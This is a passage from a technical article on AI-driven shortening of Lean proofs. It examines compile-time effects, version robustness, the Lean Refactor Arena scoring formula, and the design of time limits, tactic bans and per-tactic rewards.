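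The two slow proofs from Gu and colleagues show how strong this effect can be. Compile time rose by 1,091% for the AIME problem and by 1,432% for `mathd_numbertheory_711`. Together, they add 13 percentage points to an average over 194 proofs. In Lu and colleagues' test, ProofOptimizer's miniF2F proofs were 12.9% slower on average. If the two proofs slowed down by the same factors in that test, they account for the whole increase, and the average change across the other 192 was close to zero.

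A few proofs could also explain Lean Refactor's 104%. If ten proofs went from about 1.1 seconds to about 31, and the other 184 did as well as the reranked proofs did on average, the results would match both published averages. The real distribution may be different, but Lu and colleagues also attribute the negative average to a few proofs that slowed by large factors.

Total time matters most to someone compiling all 194 proofs together. The median and the worst few cases would be more useful for judging what shortening is likely to do to one proof, but Lu and colleagues report only averages.

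On miniF2F, the same system without strategies produced proofs that compiled 26.6% faster on average, nearly as good as the 30.2% after reranking. So reranking there mostly undid the harm from strategies chosen by similarity alone. On PutnamBench, the strategies helped with or without reranking. In the published algorithm, compile time influences only which strategies the model sees. The algorithm still decides whether to keep a change by checking whether the proof got shorter, so a short but slow proof can get through. Lu and colleagues don't give the lengths of the reranked proofs, which would show how much shortening the system gave up for the extra speed.

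They also tested four research projects in Lean, where they measured heartbeats because it is hard to time one proof inside a large project. With strategies chosen by similarity, the proofs from PhysLean, a library of formalized physics, became 27.7% shorter. The average percentage change in their heartbeats was a 22% rise, but the average change in the count was a drop of 2,609 per proof. Reranking turned the 22% rise into a 7.5% drop. The percentage and the count also disagreed on a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, where the system without strategies cut heartbeats by 0.4% on average but added an average of 946 per proof. This can happen when a proof that already uses many heartbeats gets worse.

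### What else shortening improves

Lu and colleagues counted how many outside statements, such as Mathlib lemmas, each proof uses. Across seven collections, the number fell after shortening in 42% to 67% of proofs and rose in 6% to 25%. They take this as evidence of "genuine logical simplification", because the shorter proofs don't seem to rely on more powerful lemmas.

The count supports only the narrower claim that the scripts name fewer lemmas, which makes them easier to write and maintain. Lean may still use just as many lemmas. By this measure, a miniF2F proof uses 2.66 outside statements on average, far fewer than `linarith` or `simp_all` alone can put into a proof term, so the count must leave out most of the lemmas that tactics find. The short proof of `amc12_2001_p21` names no lemmas, yet it makes Lean work through 526 cases.

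Shorter proofs might also last longer. New versions of Lean and Mathlib rename lemmas and change how tactics behave, which breaks old proofs. Lu and colleagues took proofs that worked in Lean 4.19 and tried them, unchanged, in later versions up to 4.29:

| Still valid in Lean 4.29 | miniF2F, of 194 | PutnamBench, of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Original proofs | 140 | 52 |
| Shortened by ProofOptimizer | 161 | 42 |
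| Shortened by Lean Refactor | 166 | 43 |

Shortening helped on miniF2F and hurt on PutnamBench, so Lu and colleagues conclude that its effect depends on the problem collection. This may be because a shorter proof has fewer steps that can break, but each step depends more on exactly what a tactic does. Having fewer steps may matter more for the easier miniF2F problems, and the dependence on tactics for the harder PutnamBench ones, though nobody has tested this.

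Short proofs may also be better training material. Gu and colleagues trained two copies of a model on proofs of the same theorems, one on the original proofs (147 tokens on average) and the other on shortened versions (85 tokens). The copy trained on the shortened proofs did about 2% better on miniF2F. They call the result preliminary, and a difference this small could easily change if they repeated the training. But even if the two copies had done equally well, the shortened proofs would be preferable because they contain fewer tokens to train on.

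Neither study reports term sizes or separate kernel checking times. They give only total times from Lean's profiler or heartbeat counts. So we know that shortened proofs usually compile faster, but not whether their terms are smaller or the kernel checks them faster. A shorter script could elaborate faster and still produce a larger term, which would matter to anyone who rechecks saved terms with an independent checker. Kernel time would not be hard to measure, since the profiler can list type checking separately, as it did for Stoll's lemma.

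### Scoring length and work together

The obvious remedy is to reward models for both short scripts and little computation. The Lean Refactor Arena, a competition for a workshop at the NeurIPS 2026 conference, does this. Entrants receive 60 theorems with working proofs and try to improve them. Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak (2026), in *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen*, give the score for each proof as

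$$S = \tfrac{1}{3}(L + H + C), \qquad L = 100\left(1 - \frac{t}{t_{\text{ref}}}\right), \qquad H = 100\left(1 - \frac{h}{h_{\text{ref}}}\right).$$

Here t is the number of tokens, h is the number of heartbeats, and the reference values are those of the original proof. C is the percentage of the required Lean versions in which the new proof works. Returning the original proof unchanged scores 33.3.

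A drastic slowdown lowers the score sharply under this formula because H has no lower limit. Suppose a new proof has 95% fewer tokens but needs twelve times as many heartbeats. Then L is 95, H is −1,100, and the score is about −302 even if the proof works in every version. The lack of a lower limit made Lean Refactor's average hard to interpret, but it is useful here because no reduction in tokens can offset such a slowdown.

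A shorter proof can still outscore the original if the slowdown is smaller. One with 60% fewer tokens and 50% more heartbeats gains about three points. Removing a token raises L by 100/t_ref and removing a heartbeat raises H by 100/h_ref, so a token is worth h_ref/t_ref heartbeats. *Compile-Gated Lean Proof Refactoring with Enterprise Agent Practices* (Cheng, 2026) calculates this exchange rate for all 60 theorems. The median is 30 heartbeats per token, and the range is 1.4 to 16,013. At the top of that range, an entrant could add almost 16,000 heartbeats, about 8% of Lean's usual limit for a whole declaration, to save one token. Unlike the fixed exchange rate between length and time in Levin's measure, this one depends on how someone wrote the original proof.

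Entrants improved both parts of the score. Cheng's entry cut tokens by 77% and heartbeats by 82% on average, and every proof worked in every required version. It scored 86.3, and the best entry scored 92.6. The system by Milikic and colleagues scored 82.2, the highest among entries that used openly available models. These results suggest that short proofs don't have to be slow if someone checks both quantities during the search. The system by Milikic and colleagues can also show the model how long the kernel takes, but the score includes that time only as far as it shows up in heartbeats.

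A better formula doesn't stop people from exploiting the way it counts tokens. Suppose t is a proof of "P and Q and R". A script might begin by naming the three parts:

```
obtain ⟨hp, hq, hr⟩ := t
```

This line has ten tokens. Without it, the script can refer to the proof of Q as `t.2.1`, the first part of the second part of t. The tokenizer counts that as one token, the same as `hq`. Cheng's program makes this kind of replacement automatically, and also lets scripts use the names Lean generates for assumptions instead of names someone has chosen. These changes don't affect the logic, but they remove labels a reader could have used.

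The score also leaves out the computation used to search for the proofs. Cheng's final run made 24,210 calls to language models, cost $166.33, and took 17 hours. Milikic and colleagues ran a model on four large graphics processors for two days. The competition limits the search to $3 per problem for commercial models or 48 hours for open ones, but using less than the limit doesn't improve the score.

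### Time limits, banned tactics and charges per tactic

A time limit is simpler than a combined score. A 60-second limit would reject ProofOptimizer's proof of `mathd_numbertheory_711`, which takes 74.63 seconds, but accept its AIME proof, which takes 10.84. A ten-second limit would reject both. It would also reject many harmless proofs, because the original PutnamBench proofs in Lu and colleagues' test must have averaged more than ten seconds for reranking to save as much time as it did.

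It would be better to compare each new proof with the original and reject it if it needs more heartbeats. That rules out both slow proofs without penalising theorems that are hard to begin with. Comparing with the previous round's proof wouldn't work as well, because if each round may be 10% slower than the last, eight rounds can more than double the time. The limit still wouldn't reward making a proof faster than the original. Heartbeats also count only Lean's own memory allocations, so they wouldn't include work done by an outside program, such as the SAT solver behind `bv_decide`.

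Another approach is to ban particular tactics or commands. Cheng lists some of the Arena's rules, which forbid entrants to use `native_decide`, add axioms, define new syntax or introduce auxiliary declarations. These bans block several of the tricks from the last section, such as hiding a long proof behind a new tactic, but `decide` and `grind` are still allowed.

Extending the ban to every tactic that can be slow would be hard. Banning `interval_cases` would have prevented ProofOptimizer's slow proof of `mathd_numbertheory_711`, but the faster original uses it too, and so does the fast proof of `amc12_2001_p21`. Milikic and colleagues seem right to tell their model to measure rather than "assign a universal cost to a tactic".

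A similar problem arises when a reward subtracts one point for each tactic. Reinforcement learning can train models to find proofs as well as shorten them. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system trained this way to find proofs in Lean. A penalty per tactic would encourage such a model to prefer proofs with few steps. But the penalty for `omega` would be the same as for a tactic that makes one small logical step, and the penalty for the last line of the short proof of `mathd_numbertheory_711`, which splits on m, splits on n and calls `simp_all`, would be three points at most. The reward could instead subtract a point each time Lean runs a tactic. The penalty for that line would then be up to 5,113 points, because Lean runs the first tactic once, the second 71 times and the third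 up to 5,041 times. This would discourage needless case splits, but it would not count the work inside a single call. The penalty for the AIME proof would be two points, even though its one call to `simp_all` may rewrite thousands of terms, and the penalty for a proof by `decide` would be one point however long the kernel had to compute.
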